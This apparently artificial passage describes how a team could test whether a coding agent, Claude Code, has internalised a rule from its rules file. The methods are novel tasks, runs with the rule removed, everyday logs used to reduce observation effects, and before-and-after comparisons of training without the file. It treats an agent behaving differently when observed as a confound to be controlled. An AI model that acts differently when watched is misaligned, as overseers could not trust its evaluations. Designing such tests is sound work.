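A rule that is internalised in the behavioural sense guides conduct across cases without reminders or observation, so the test has to include new cases. The file stays loaded, but the test should use tasks the team didn't have in mind when it wrote the rules, such as a commit that changes only the documentation or a project-wide rename that would alter old scripts. The user shouldn't mention the rules, and nobody should ask a canary question until the work is over.

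Good behaviour in these cases supports the claim only if it depends on the rule, so the team also has to run them with the rule removed or altered. The effect of being observed is harder to rule out, because the team can learn what the agent did only by recording it. Logs of everyday work come closest to showing unobserved behaviour, since the tool keeps them whether or not anyone is running a test.

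To test the training sense, the team has to remove the file and start a new session, because the old one may contain the rule or examples of the agent following it. The team also has to turn off Claude Code's saved notes, including any that its subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task) keep. If the agent still stages files by name, the cause is probably in its weights, but it may have had that habit all along. To show that a particular round of training instilled the rule, someone would have to compare the model before and after that training, both times without the file.
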